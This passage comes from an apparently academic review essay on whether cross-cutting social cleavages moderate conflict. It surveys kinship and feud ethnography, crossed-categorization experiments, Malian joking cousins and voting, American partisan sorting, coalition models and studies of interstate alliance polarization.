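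The measures have a more basic fault. Grueter and White's classes show how many marriages leave the community but not where they go. A village that finds all its wives in a single allied village would count as fully open, although it might have no in-laws among its enemies. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, Shane Macfarlan and colleagues found in 2014 that the exchange of brides was associated with men joining forces to kill. Grueter and White take this to imply that marriage can lead to more internal war, since it gives men allies to fight beside. Such marriages connect two families while deepening the division between their coalition and its victims.

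The large comparisons count against the broad claim that societies in which people marry outside their own group are more peaceful. The Tonga case supports Gluckman's narrower claim, that a man with in-laws on the other side will press for a settlement, but that claim has not had a proper statistical test. A fair test would record the marriages between pairs of neighbouring groups before a killing and see whether the pairs with more marriages settled sooner.

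Marriage patterns also tend to go with residence patterns. When every woman leaves home to marry and every man stays, a village has in-laws in the surrounding villages, while its men remain a close group of brothers and cousins. The village then has both the husbands with divided loyalties that Gluckman described and Otterbein's fraternal interest groups. If both effects on feuding are real, they could roughly cancel out.

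### When kinship obligations line up

Another test of the thesis is to look at societies where a person's obligations do not cross. In a segmentary lineage society, everyone traces descent through one line, usually the father's, from a common ancestor. The descendants of each of his sons form a segment, those of each grandson a smaller segment inside it, and so on down to a few households. These segments also organise politics, justice and residence. If two men quarrel, each can call on everyone who is more closely related to him than to his opponent. A fight between brothers therefore involves hardly anybody else, while one between men whose last common ancestor lived eight generations ago may involve thousands.

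These are nested circles of the kind Simmel described. By contrast, some peoples, such as the Lozi of Zambia, count kin through both parents. A Lozi child may settle and inherit in the village of any of several relatives on either side. Gluckman believed that Anglo-Saxon England worked similarly. The kin who could claim payment for a death included relatives through both men and women, out to distant cousins, so in a long-settled district some people would have been kin to both the victim and the killer.

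In *Segmentary Lineage Organization and Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Moscona, Nunn and Robinson (2020) classified 145 African ethnic groups using ethnographies, most of which date from the 1940s to the 1970s. They counted a group as segmentary if it recognised descent through one line, if its segments determined political allegiance and administration, and if close relatives lived near each other. Seventy-four groups met all three conditions and 71 did not. They then counted the deadly conflicts on each group's traditional land between 1997 and 2014, and found about twice as many on the land of segmentary groups.

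This gap could have come from differences in land, climate or colonial history, so Moscona and colleagues also compared neighbours. They identified 68 pairs of adjacent groups in which only one was segmentary, divided the land into 10 km by 10 km squares, and compared squares close to the border on either side. Soil, rainfall and distance from the capital change little over a few kilometres, but the kinship system changes abruptly at the border. Survey data confirmed that people's ethnic identity also changes at the mapped borders. The segmentary side again had more conflict. When the researchers repeated the comparison with neighbours that had the same kind of lineage system but differed in some other custom, they found no effect.

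Segmentary organisation had its largest effects on retaliatory attacks, conflicts with many deaths and how long conflicts lasted. Its effect on whether a new conflict began was much smaller and often not statistically significant. Quarrels seem to start about as often in both kinds of society but to grow more in segmentary ones. This fits Coser's version of the theory, which concerned the intensity of conflicts rather than their number.

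The study by Moscona and colleagues is the strongest evidence in this field that aligned obligations make conflict worse, but it is less direct evidence that crossing ties make it milder. They did not measure marriages or friendships between segments, and their comparison group includes peoples organised by village, by age group or by kinship through both parents. They explain the result by arguing that lineage obligations supply fighters quickly and in large numbers. That alone could account for it, even if having in-laws on the other side made no one reluctant to fight. They also had to identify conflicts by place, since records rarely give the ethnicity of the people who fought.

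Moscona and colleagues give the Nuer as a well-documented example of a segmentary lineage society whose quarrels escalate, whereas Gluckman had used them to show how feuds are contained. Moscona and colleagues cite Evans-Pritchard on a long feud between two sections of one Nuer tribe, which all the villages of each section joined. Gluckman could accept this feud because he expected ties to restrain neighbours, not distant sections. He noted that Nuer men fought men of their own village with clubs and kept their spears for men of other villages.

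The two accounts conflict more seriously over local disputes. Gluckman's argument relies on male-line relatives having scattered, whereas Moscona and colleagues counted a society as segmentary only if close relatives lived near one another. They also found that segmentary groups had more of the most local conflicts, in which both parties probably came from the same village or local ethnic group. Gluckman's account implies that neighbours and in-laws should be most able to stop disputes of this kind.

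## Mixed identities among voters and in the laboratory

The Nuer husband in Gluckman's account had practical reasons not to fight his in-laws, since his children could lose cattle and protection in a quarrel. Divided loyalty may also work more simply, by leading people to judge an outsider less harshly when they share some other group with him, even if they have nothing to lose by a quarrel. Social psychologists have tested this on people with no existing feud, and political scientists have looked for the same effect among voters.

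### Rating insiders and outsiders

The usual experiment goes back to *Crossed category memberships in intergroup relations* (Deschamps and Doise, 1978). As *Crossed categorization outside the lab* (Grigoryan, 2019) explains, researchers cross two ways of dividing people, which gives four kinds of people for participants to rate. For a Catholic weaver in the second town, Catholic weavers are insiders by both religion and trade, and Protestant shepherds are outsiders by both. Catholic shepherds and Protestant weavers are insiders by one and outsiders by the other.

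Deschamps and Doise reasoned that people exaggerate both the differences between two categories and the similarities within each. When a second division cuts across the first, these exaggerations work against each other, so the categories should seem less distinct and people should favour their own side less. *The crossed-categorization hypothesis* (2004) points out that hardly anyone had checked whether the categories did seem less distinct. Its experiments found that they did, but that people favoured their own side just as much.

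Participants typically rate double insiders highest, double outsiders lowest and mixed targets in between. *Crossed-categorization, evaluation, and face recognition* found that shared and unshared memberships simply added up in people's evaluations, but that participants recognised the faces of double insiders better than everyone else's. Other researchers have found, less encouragingly, that people rated a mixed target no better than someone they knew only as an outsider. This result is in line with an argument that Rupert Brown and John Turner made in 1979.

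Whether crossing reduces bias depends on which ratings one compares. Suppose the Catholic weaver rates people out of ten. If she knew only their religion, she might give Catholics 7 and Protestants 5, a gap of 2 points. Now suppose she also knows their occupation, and each membership they share with her adds two points. She gives Catholic weavers 8, Catholic shepherds and Protestant weavers 6, and Protestant shepherds 4. The gap between Catholic weavers and Protestant shepherds is 4 points, double the gap when she knew only religion. The average gap between Catholics and Protestants is still 2, and there is no gap between Catholic shepherds and Protestant weavers.

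Mullen, Migdal and Hewstone (2001) found more or less this in *Crossed categorization versus simple categorization and intergroup evaluations*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. Whether crossing increased or decreased bias depended on how they defined bias. Grigoryan cites the meta-analysis among the evidence that a second dimension reduces bias, which is a more favourable reading than the result supports.

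Mullen and colleagues compared crossed groups with a single division, but Coser's argument calls for comparing them with two divisions that coincide. In the first town, every Protestant is also a shepherd, so the Catholic weaver would give all 500 of them a 4. The average gap between her ratings of the two churches would be 4 points, twice what it is in the second town. Simple addition is therefore enough for Coser's argument, even if crossing does nothing to make people more generous. The weaver's average rating of the whole town would be 6 in both cases, but in the second town she would give the lowest rating to 250 people instead of 500, and no longer to everyone in the other church.

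The example also gives trade and religion equal weight, which is unlikely in practice. Grigoryan sees the four-target design as a way to find out how much each membership counts when researchers use real social categories. If religion were worth five points and trade half a point, belonging to the weavers' guild would do little to improve Catholics' opinion of its Protestant members.

### Seeing one's own groups as crossing

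An experimenter can show participants both of a target's group memberships, but outside the laboratory people have to notice them for themselves. Roccas and Brewer (2002) argued in *Social Identity Complexity* that what matters is how far people see their own groups as having different members. A Catholic weaver who thinks of weavers as Catholics has a simple identity in this sense, even if half the guild is Protestant. If she accepts that many weavers are not Catholic, her identity is more complex, and she sees more people as belonging with her.

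In their first studies, complexity was related to tolerance of outsiders, personal values and stress. Complexity could make people more tolerant, but tolerant people may also be readier to notice Protestants in their guild. The link with stress is more worrying for Coser's thesis, because if stress leads people to see their groups as coinciding, the threat of violence could make them less aware of their cross-cutting ties before anyone had left a mixed guild or moved house.

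Most early research studied members of ethnic majorities. A later paper, also called *Social identity complexity*, compared Anglo-Australian and Asian-Australian students and found that the Asian-Australians saw more overlap among their groups. They may have been right, if their friends, churches and clubs did overlap more. Either way, two groups can see the same cleavage differently, but Selway's index gives a single score for the whole population.

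### Joking cousins in Mali

In Mali, a surname indicates a person's ethnic group and also their joking cousins, who belong to families with which theirs has an old alliance. Under this custom, called *cousinage*, joking cousins exchange ritual insults even if they have never met. Many of these alliances cross ethnic lines. For example, a Keita, who is Malinké, can start on the standard jokes as soon as he meets a Coulibaly, who is Bambara.

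Malian parties do not form along ethnic lines, and ethnicity does not predict votes well. In *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting*, Dunning and Harrison (2010) used an experiment to test whether *cousinage* helps explain this. Dunning (2008) described the design in *Natural and Field Experiments* before seeing the main results, so the researchers are less likely to have fitted their hypotheses to the data.

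They filmed actors giving a typical campaign speech in Bambara, the common language of the capital, Bamako. They then approached people in all the city's neighbourhoods, either outside their homes or by knocking on doors. Each participant gave their name and ethnic group, watched the speech alone through headphones, and rated the speech and the politician. The questions covered his competence, likeability and intelligence, and whether the speech made them want to vote for him.

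Only the politician's surname varied. For a participant named Keita, the researchers might choose from names such as these:

| | Joking cousin | Not a joking cousin |
|---|---|---|
| **Same ethnic group** | Sissoko, Konaté | Diané |
| **Different ethnic group** | Coulibaly, Touré | Diallo, Cissé |

In a fifth condition the politician had no name, and in a sixth he had the participant's own surname, to check whether people simply liked politicians who shared their surname. The researchers randomly assigned participants to conditions, so differences in the ratings should reflect the name rather than differences among the participants.

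In the 2009 working paper by Dunning and Harrison, participants found a politician's promises more credible if he came from their ethnic group, and also if he was a joking cousin. Neither tie became the dominant basis for choosing a candidate, but *cousinage* gave voters a separate reason to trust some politicians from other ethnic groups. This resembles the additive effects that psychologists found in the laboratory. Dunning had predicted the two separate effects but had no strong view on whether one would change the size of the other.

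The participants were not a random sample of Bamako. They resembled the city's census figures in several respects, but included too few women. In the first field trial, 169 participants were given only a politician's surname and more than 14 ethnic groups to choose from, and they identified his group correctly 75% of the time. They were worse at telling cousins from non-cousins. The researchers' list of alliances contained mistakes, but Malians themselves also disagree about which families joke with which. After a second trial with 47 people, the researchers kept only the alliances that everyone recognises, so the main results concern well-known ties. Obscure ties presumably help a politician less, since a voter must know about a tie before it can affect her opinion of him.

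A later survey by Letrouit and Selod, reported in the World Bank's *Joking about land?*, tested the custom by asking more than a thousand people in and around Bamako about fictional land sales. About 75% thought it risky to buy a plot without formal title from someone who was not a cousin. The figure was 7 percentage points lower when the seller was a cousin. For plots with formal title, it made no difference whether the seller was a cousin.

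When respondents had to imagine selling a risky plot themselves, they became more likely to choose a buyer who was not a cousin. Letrouit and Selod connect this with a belief that society, or fate, will punish anyone who cheats a cousin, which resembles a Nuer man's fear of being cursed by his mother's brother. The tie protected the cousin, but the seller still meant to sell the plot, so another buyer would bear the loss.

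### Americans whose identities line up with their party

The United States may show the opposite process, in which social divisions that once cut across each other come to coincide. Many political scientists believe that race, religion and place of residence now match party more closely than they used to, a change they call social sorting. Over the same period, Americans have come to dislike the other party much more. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats and Republicans gave the opposing party an average of 46.6 in 1980 and 18.7 in 2020, according to Bergeron-Boutin (2024), *Measuring Social Sorting and Its Association With Affective Polarization*. Their ratings of their own party hardly changed.

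In *A Cross-Cutting Calm*, Mason (2016) tested whether sorted people react more strongly to politics. She asked 1,100 American adults how strongly they identified as Democrats or Republicans, liberals or conservatives, and as black, evangelical, secular or supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement. A fully sorted Republican was a conservative evangelical who identified with the Tea Party. Each participant then read one of four invented blog posts. Two predicted an easy election victory, one for the participant's party and one for its opponents. The other two each predicted success for one side's policies without naming a party. Afterwards, participants reported how angry or enthusiastic the post had made them.

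The sorted participants reacted more strongly to all four messages. Strong party identity or extreme opinions alone had less consistent effects. But the most sorted people were about as emotional as other strong partisans. Most of the difference came from people with the most cross-cutting identities, who Mason found stayed unusually calm. They were less angry at threats than even the weakest partisans or people with the most moderate opinions. In her later book, Mason also found them less hostile to the other party's supporters, according to the Hoover Institution's *Do Partisans Hate Each Other More Than Ever?*.

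The experiment randomized which post people read but could not randomize their identities. A black evangelical Republican may differ from a white one in many ways besides having mixed identities, and those differences might explain the calmer reaction. According to the Polarization Research Lab's summary of Mason's article, her analysis of sorting never fully controlled for party identity and extreme ideology together. The article also does not formally report tests of whether the effect of each kind of message depended on how sorted the reader was, although its supplementary materials include partial tests.

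In a thesis, Bergeron-Boutin objects to counting "liberal" and "conservative" as social identities, because they are closer to political opinions, and proposes a different measure based on national election surveys from 1972 to 2020. A statistical model predicts each person's party from their social characteristics. People whose party can be predicted with confidence are classed as sorted, and those whose party is uncertain are classed as cross-pressured. Selway's index measures roughly the same thing for whole countries.

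On this measure, sorting rose only modestly unless ideology counted as an identity. Sorted people tended to be more hostile to the other party, but Bergeron-Boutin calls this evidence suggestive and does not claim that sorting caused the hostility. A modest change in who belongs to each party seems unlikely to explain a fall of nearly 28 points by itself. People's perceptions of the parties may have changed more than the parties did. Bergeron-Boutin thinks researchers have paid too little attention to the difference between actual and perceived sorting, which is close to Roccas and Brewer's point. Alternatively, people's opinions may have sorted by party, and this may matter more than their social backgrounds. *The Rise of Affective Polarization* criticizes earlier research for sometimes confusing the two.

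### Mixed company and political participation

A person with mixed identities can still have friends who all belong to one group. A Catholic weaver, for example, may work beside Protestants all day but discuss politics only with Catholics. In *Cross-Cutting Social Networks* (2002), the American political scientist Diana Mutz used survey data to relate contact with opposing views to political tolerance, the willingness to let groups one dislikes exercise their rights. She also ran a laboratory experiment that exposed people either to views they shared or to views they opposed. Both the survey and the experiment supported her argument that hearing opposing views makes people more tolerant.

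In *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation*, Mutz found that people whose networks contained more disagreement took less part in politics. They may feel less sure of their own position, or may keep quiet to avoid straining a friendship. Mason's calm participants are consistent with this finding, since they showed less enthusiasm as well as less anger. Critics replied that the trade-off between hearing opposing views and taking part need not trouble people who want more participation in democracy, and Mutz answered them in *Reflections on Hearing the Other Side, in Theory and in Practice*.

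The surveys cannot show that disagreement discourages political participation, because activists may prefer like-minded friends. To test the effect directly, Shi (2015), in *Cross-cutting Messages and Voter Turnout*, posted cards to a random sample of Democrats and Republicans in North Carolina before a vote on same-sex marriage, giving some arguments for their own side and others arguments against it. The opposing arguments reduced turnout, as Mutz would expect, though a card from a stranger puts no friendship at risk. However, Jörg Matthes and colleagues pooled 48 studies in 2019 and found essentially no overall relationship between contact with opposing views and participation. I think the evidence suggests that mixed company sometimes discourages political activity, but nobody has yet shown that it generally does.

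In 1996, Mutz found little conversation across political lines in most Americans' networks. She returned to the question about 25 years later in *The Persistence of Cross-Cutting Discussion in a Politicized Public Sphere* (2025), partly because a theory based on a single point in time is weakly supported. As her title indicates, such conversation has persisted despite the rise in hostility between the parties, so that hostility cannot simply result from Americans no longer talking to opponents.

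### From attitudes to violence

None of these studies measured violence, and a rating or a vote is a weak substitute. The prejudices that affect how people vote may differ from those that matter in organised killing. Even dislike is hard to measure with a survey. In a 2022 study, James Druckman and colleagues asked Americans about a typical supporter of the other party, instead of leaving them to picture one, and many expressed indifference rather than hostility. Because violence needs only a small number of people, a country's average rating of political opponents could also improve while a few thousand people with fully aligned identities became more dangerous.

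If Mutz is right about participation, the effect on violence could go either way. People with friends on both sides would be poor recruits for a militia, which supports the thesis. But they might also stay away from the meetings where their own side decides what to do, leaving the decisions to people with no such friends. Gluckman's argument requires more than reluctance to fight. The man living among his kin's enemies had to press his relatives to pay, and the Tonga settlement came about because a mother did something similar. Someone who responds to divided loyalty by keeping out of politics exerts no such pressure.

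Attitudes measured in peacetime may also change when politicians give people a reason to choose one identity over another. For *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, Robertson and Pop-Eleches surveyed 2,700 citizens of Kyrgyzstan in late 2010 and early 2011, a few months after a major outbreak of ethnic violence. They argue that the characteristics of a cleavage influence how people respond when politicians offer them an alliance along it. On this view, a cross-cutting identity gives leaders an opportunity to build a coalition, which they may or may not use.

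The Tuareg and the Songhay, two peoples of northern Mali, are joking cousins, but Bridges from Bamako's *What's to love about Mali* (2013), written during the war there, observed that this had not prevented conflict between them. The writer still hoped that joking relations would help the country survive the war, but reported one Malian's opinion that the cousinage between these two peoples was "non-binding". Dunning and Harrison's participants lived in the capital, far from the northern fighting, and judged politicians through ties that everyone there recognised.

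## Shifting coalitions in politics and between states

Divided loyalty restrains people who care about or depend on someone on the other side of a dispute. Shifting coalitions could also restrain people who have no such tie. These people would hold back because they may later need their opponents as allies, and the losers would accept defeat because they expect to win on other issues.

Suppose the town has 600 weavers and 400 shepherds, 600 Protestants and 400 Catholics, and settles its quarrels by vote. If every weaver is Protestant and every shepherd Catholic, the same 600 people win the votes on both wool and the school, and the other 400 lose both. If both churches have the same mix of trades, there are 360 Protestant weavers, 240 Protestant shepherds, 240 Catholic weavers and 160 Catholic shepherds. The Protestant weavers still win both votes, but they need Catholic help to win on wool.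 If they treat Catholics badly over the school, the Catholic weavers can side with the shepherds, and the Protestant weavers will lose the wool vote by 640 to 360. This gives them a reason to compromise even if they dislike Catholics. Crossing reduces the number of permanent losers from 400 to the 160 Catholic shepherds, who still lose both votes.

James Madison argued along these lines in the tenth *Federalist* paper (1787). He feared a majority united by a single interest, and thought a large republic would have too many interests for such a majority to form often. David Truman developed a similar theme about American interest groups in *The Governmental Process* (1951). Robert Dahl argued in 1971 that political conflict is more likely to stay moderate where no ethnic, religious or regional group is kept out of government "indefinitely". A group that expects to stay out has more reason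 to obstruct the government or use unconstitutional means against it. Research on civil war has examined whether excluded groups do rebel more often.

### When crossing helps the excluded faction

Gordon and colleagues built their three-faction model to find out when this reasoning holds. In the model, the two factions closest to each other govern and set policy halfway between their positions, and the third faction's loss is its distance from that policy. Gordon and colleagues assume that a large loss tempts a faction to subvert the political system, but a faction may put up with a large loss if it would lose even more by rebelling.

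In the simplest version, factions can only be for or against each proposal. A wants (0, 0), while B and C both want (1, 1). B and C set policy at (1, 1), which leaves A with a loss of √2, or about 1.41. If C instead wants (0, 1), it agrees with A on the first question and with B on the second. C is equally close to both and can govern with either. If it joins B, they set policy at (½, 1) and A's loss is √(0.25 + 1), or about 1.12. If it joins A, B's loss is the same. When the divisions cross, the excluded faction loses less and has a realistic chance of governing next time.

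The result is less reliable when positions can vary by degree. In the earlier example, C's move from (−2, 2) to (0, 4) raises the Rae–Taylor score from 0 to 1/3 but leaves C worse off. A and B set policy at (½, ½) both before and after the move. The squared gap between C's position and the policy falls from 6.25 to 0.25 on the first question but rises from 2.25 to 12.25 on the second. C's total loss therefore rises from √8.5 to √12.5, even though C now has an ally on one question.

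Crossing can also increase the loss of a faction that has not moved. Suppose A wants (0, 0), B wants (1, 1) and C wants (1.9, 1.5). B and C are the closest pair on both questions and govern together. If C moves to (2.1, 1.5), B becomes closer to A than to C on the first question, so the lines now cross, meaning that the closest pair differs between questions. But B and C are still the closest pair overall, and their shared policy moves further from A, raising A's loss from 1.91 to 1.99.

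Gordon and colleagues then considered increasing crossing while keeping the average disagreement among the three factions the same. If the average is low enough, more crossing always reduces the largest loss, but if it is high, more crossing can either reduce or increase that loss. This is discouraging for Coser's thesis, because the mechanism is most dependable in societies whose factions are already fairly close. When they used a finer measure of crossing and gave both questions equal weight, they found the expected effect only at intermediate levels of disagreement. Their 2015 paper is an unfinished draft, but these examples are easy to check by hand.

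In all these cases a single coalition decides both questions. A constitution could instead let a different majority decide each one, for instance by having separate bodies decide school policy and trade policy. In the all-or-nothing example, A and C would then decide the first question, and B and C the second. Policy would be (0, 1), which is what C wants, and A and B would each have a loss of 1, rather than one of them having a loss of 1.12.

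Deciding questions separately usually helps the worst-off faction when divisions cut across each other, but Gordon and colleagues found an exception. Suppose C wants (0.48, 3), which is near the middle on the first question and extreme on the second. If one coalition decides everything, A and B set policy at (½, ½), and C gets almost what it wants on the first question without taking part. If the questions are separate, A and C govern on the first and compromise at 0.24, which is worse for C. C's total loss rises only slightly in this example, from 2.50 to 2.51. A more general drawback is that separate majorities can produce a combination of policies that all three factions like less than some alternative.

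### How much the second cleavage has to matter

The model also bears on the dispute over salience. Rabushka and Shepsle held that the second cleavage must matter politically. If a town's customs require people to settle religious differences in private, for example, whether religion cuts across trade makes no difference to politics. Dahl held that the cleavages must not all matter equally, since a Catholic weaver who cares as much about the school as about wool has no obvious reason to set one quarrel aside for the sake of the other.

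Gordon and colleagues represent salience by giving each question a weight, with the two weights adding up to 1. They describe a case in which A wants (0, 0), B wants (1, 1) and C wants (−⅓, 1⅔). C is closest to A on the first question and to B on the second. Working through the distances gives these coalitions:

| Weight on the second question | Governing factions | Excluded faction |
|---|---|---|
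| Less than 1/3 | A and C | B |
| Between 1/3 and 7/12 | A and B | C |
| More than 7/12 | B and C | A |

If either question clearly dominates, C governs. If they matter about equally, A and B govern without C, even though C would be in the winning coalition on each question alone. This fits Dahl's claim from C's point of view, but A and B are both in government only when the weights are about equal. In the model generally, a change in salience that brings the factions closer to a change of coalition may raise or lower the largest loss, so neither claim holds as a general rule.

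When separate majorities decide the two questions, how important each question is doesn't affect who decides it. A faction may then have a say only on a question that hardly matters, which is close to what worried Rabushka and Shepsle.

Gordon and colleagues recount two historical cases, the first from Britain between 1688 and 1742. Landowners and financiers disagreed about taxes and government debt, while landowners disagreed among themselves about religious toleration. David Stasavage argued in 2003 that the Whigs in Parliament held together by compromising on toleration, the royal succession and the land tax. That tax paid the interest on the public debt, and because lenders were confident it would continue, Britain could borrow cheaply. In this case cross-cutting divisions produced moderation at home, and the cheap credit helped Britain fight wars abroad.

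The United States offers a test of what happens when an issue becomes more salient. After Andrew Jackson's election in 1828, national politics mainly concerned economic questions such as tariffs and a national bank. The rise of abolitionism in the 1830s made slavery more prominent. Northern and Southern Democrats largely rejected abolitionism, while the Whig party included both supporters and opponents of slavery. This roughly matched the all-or-nothing example, since Southern Whigs agreed with Northern Whigs on the economy and with Democrats on slavery. Southern Whigs and Democrats together passed the "gag rules", which stopped the House of Representatives from considering abolitionist petitions.

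By the Congress of 1853–54, slavery had replaced the economy as the main dividing issue. The Whigs collapsed, the antislavery Republicans replaced them as the other major party, and the main political divisions no longer cut across one another. The Civil War began in 1861.

This sequence is compatible with both claims about salience. Dahl could point out that the parties co-operated across regions while slavery mattered less in national politics than the economy. Rabushka and Shepsle could reply that once economic divisions mattered too little, they stopped moderating the conflict over slavery. The case is stronger evidence against measures that leave out salience, because an index of how region and economic interest crossed might have changed little while the conflict between North and South became far more dangerous.

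It is harder to show that the loss of cross-cutting ties caused the war. The growing conflict over slavery destroyed the Whig coalition, so its collapse may have been as much a symptom of the danger as a cause. The earlier calm also depended on keeping slavery off the agenda. Enslaved people had no votes, so neither party needed them as future allies, and shifting coalitions gave politicians no reason to treat them better. Such coalitions protect only groups whose support somebody may need, and the same limit would apply to AI systems.

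### Parties that need votes from both sides

The Whigs' collapse also shows the limits of a related explanation, about politicians instead of factions. Goodin (1975), in *Cross-Cutting Cleavages and Social Conflict*, accepted that crossing cleavages seem to moderate conflict and gave two possible explanations, one of which is electoral competition. A socialist party with both Protestant and Catholic supporters cannot take an extreme position on religion without losing some of them. If voters differ on many questions, a party that wants to win must stay near the middle on most of those questions.

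This reasoning requires even less goodwill than coalition bargaining. It holds even if the Protestant and Catholic socialists detest each other, as long as their party's leaders want to win and need both groups to do so. The Whigs had reason to be cautious about slavery because they had supporters on both sides of the question. The Republicans had little to lose in the South, and in 1860 they won the presidency with almost no Southern votes.

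The other line of explanation relies on the conflicting expectations that groups place on their members. Goodin questioned how a group could arrive at a single expectation. The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person's ranking always prevails. Goodin also noted that research on social roles had found people disagreeing about what a role requires. So the Catholic weaver may not be torn between church and guild if neither has agreed on what its members should do.

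Goodin's point is also a problem for the coalition model. Gordon and colleagues give each faction one preferred policy and assume that factions can make binding agreements. Real factions contain people who disagree, and when lines of division cross, many of those disagreements are about the question the faction wants to bargain over. Catholic leaders may find it hard to promise the weavers' guild their church's support on wool when two-fifths of the congregation keep sheep.

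Cross-cutting divisions also give losing politicians a reason to inflame conflict. Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, observed that a party losing on one issue can try to inflame another that divides its opponents. His example was the Republicans after the New Deal of the 1930s, when most Americans preferred the Democrats on economic issues. Some Republicans turned to fears of communism and to law and order, which won over some Democratic voters but, in Wayman's view, embittered American politics. Their motive was the same hope of building a new majority that was supposed to keep the losing side peaceful.

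### Alliances between states

The coalition argument also applies to states, although they have no parliament to bargain in and no court that can reliably enforce their bargains. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued that war should become less frequent and less intense as a system moves from two dominant powers to several. As Wayman summarises their reasoning, in a two-sided world every dispute sets the same countries against each other, whereas with more powers an enemy on one issue may be an ally on the next. Each state must also divide its attention among several rivals, which makes a runaway arms race between any two of them less likely.

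Kenneth Waltz took the opposite view, that having to watch several rivals would lead to miscalculation and that two dominant powers could restrain their own allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Wayman argued that the two sides were partly talking about different things. Waltz was concerned with how many states held most of the power, while Deutsch and Singer were concerned with whether states clustered into two hostile camps. A system can have two superpowers without two such camps, and Wayman found almost no correlation between his measures of the two conditions.

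Wayman then tested both arguments on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, when there were between four and eight of them. At roughly five-year intervals in that period, he counted the blocs (sets of powers that all had defence pacts with one another) and added the number of powers outside any bloc. He divided that total by the number of major powers, so the score was 1 when there were no blocs and fell as the powers gathered into fewer camps. He compared changes in this score with the amount of war in the next five years, measured in the months each state spent fighting.

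A shift towards more separate camps tended to precede less war in the twentieth century (a correlation of −0.48), as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but more war in the nineteenth (0.31). Wayman suggested that nineteenth-century states may have left their alliances when they expected trouble, to keep their options open, but he could not test this. The twentieth-century result is based on just over a dozen measurements, and two of the lowest scores come from the years before the First World War and the Cold War.

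The score also doesn't measure whether ties cut across a conflict. Five powers with no alliances would score 1, although none would have an ally on any question. Wayman acknowledged that alliance data could not distinguish cross-cutting ties from the influence of neutral states, which can mediate between two camps or offer them a place to meet. He could illustrate cross-cutting ties only with examples, such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s but shared a hostility to Israel. This example also shows that a tie between two rivals can harm a third country, since the Saudi monarchy could reduce the threat from radical Arab states by helping to pay for the struggle against Israel.

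Other ways of counting blocs have given different results. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted clusters among all states and found that more clusters, and so more possible pairings between them, were associated with more war in the twentieth century. In his data for 1960, Finland and Mongolia formed one cluster, which counted as much as NATO and raised the number of possible pairings from 45 to 55. Wayman reasonably doubted that this pair had much influence on the great powers. When he compared his own measure with eight earlier ones, some were barely correlated and a few were negatively correlated.

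Wallace (1973), in *Alliance Polarization, Cross-Cutting, and International War, 1815-1964*, came closer to testing the theory because he used more than one kind of tie. He combined data on military alliances, diplomatic representation and membership of intergovernmental organisations to map states by their alignments. He then developed separate measures of polarization and of cross-cutting within and between the resulting clusters. According to Moul (1993), in *Polarization, Polynomials, and War*, Wallace found a pronounced curved relationship between polarization and war, in which the direction or strength of the association changed as polarization increased. Moul repeated the work for 1815 to 1976 and found no relationship of any shape between polarization and the number, severity or magnitude of wars. His result removes much of the support that Wallace's curve might have given to theories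 of polarization, but it does not settle whether ties across camps have their own effect.

### Trade, organisations and other ties

Later studies also examined trade and culture. Maoz (2006), in *Network Polarization, Network Interdependence, and International Conflict, 1816–2002*, studied alliance, trade, language and religious networks. The international system had more conflict when alliances were more polarized, but less when trade was more polarized. The alliance finding fits Deutsch and Singer's argument, but the trade finding does not. If separation into camps is dangerous because it leaves states with no common interests, conflict should also have been higher when trade was more polarized.

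Another approach compares pairs of states instead of whole systems. *Structural equivalence* is the degree to which two states have similar ties to the same third parties, such as shared allies. *Structural Equivalence and International Conflict* (2006) reports that pairs with similar strategic ties were consistently less likely to fight. Pairs that belonged to similar intergovernmental organisations also had less conflict, mostly in the twentieth century. However, two members of the same closed alliance would have very similar ties, so the result could reflect peace within alliances, whether or not ties between alliances reduce conflict.

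The strongest statistical support comes from Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha (2014), in *Kantian Fractionalization Predicts the Conflict Propensity of the International System*. They named their measure after Immanuel Kant, whose 1795 ideas about peace later scholars identified with democracy, trade and international institutions. For each year from 1949 to 2000, they built a network with three layers: trade between states, shared memberships of intergovernmental organisations, and links between all pairs of democracies. They then used a computer program to find communities, which are groups of states with more ties among themselves than expected from how connected each state was overall. The fractionalization score is high when these communities are tightly connected inside and weakly connected to one another. Other things being equal, it is higher when a state belongs to the same community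 in all three layers, so it comes fairly close to measuring reinforcing cleavages among states.

Years with higher fractionalization tended to precede years with more new violent disputes per pair of states (a correlation of 0.69). After adjusting for the number of variables, fractionalization and the previous year's conflict together explained about 52% of the variation in the conflict rate, compared with about 46% for a model that combined the previous year's conflict with measures of alliances and military power. Fractionalization also helped predict conflict up to seven years later, but conflict did not help predict fractionalization. Cranmer and colleagues acknowledged that this timing is consistent with causation but does not prove it. The links between democracies contributed little, if anything, to the result.

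Cranmer and colleagues' conflict measure depends on the number of pairs of states, which grows much faster than the number of states. Hegre (2005) had already described this weakness in general terms in *Polarization and Interstate Conflict*. Between 1949 and 2000, the number of states rose from 72 to 191, so the number of pairs rose from 2,556 to 18,145. If the average state had been in as many disputes at the end as at the start, disputes per pair would still have fallen by about 63%. Fractionalization also had a trend over the period, so part of its correlation with measured conflict may reflect the growing number of states. They adjusted for the previous year's conflict and several other variables, but even the version of their analysis that counted disputes directly adjusted for the number of pairs.

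Alliances pose another problem because governments choose them partly in response to the wars they expect. Hegre therefore looked at differences that governments cannot change as easily. He asked whether military disputes were more common in regions or periods in which states were sharply divided by income or political system, and briefly examined divisions in United Nations votes. His results were inconclusive, which weakens the case that division into camps causes war. But a sharp division by income alone would not show whether other ties cut across it.

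None of these studies followed states that belong to several groups at once, as a Catholic weaver does. Pomeroy, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2019), in *Multiplex communities and the emergence of international conflict*, did so for 1970 to 1990. They identified communities of states that signed agreements on science, military matters, commodities, fisheries and telecommunications, and separate communities of states with similar votes and speeches at the United Nations. For each community based on votes and speeches that two states shared, the odds that they would begin a violent conflict were about 45% lower. Sharing a community based on agreements made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for whether the states were neighbours.

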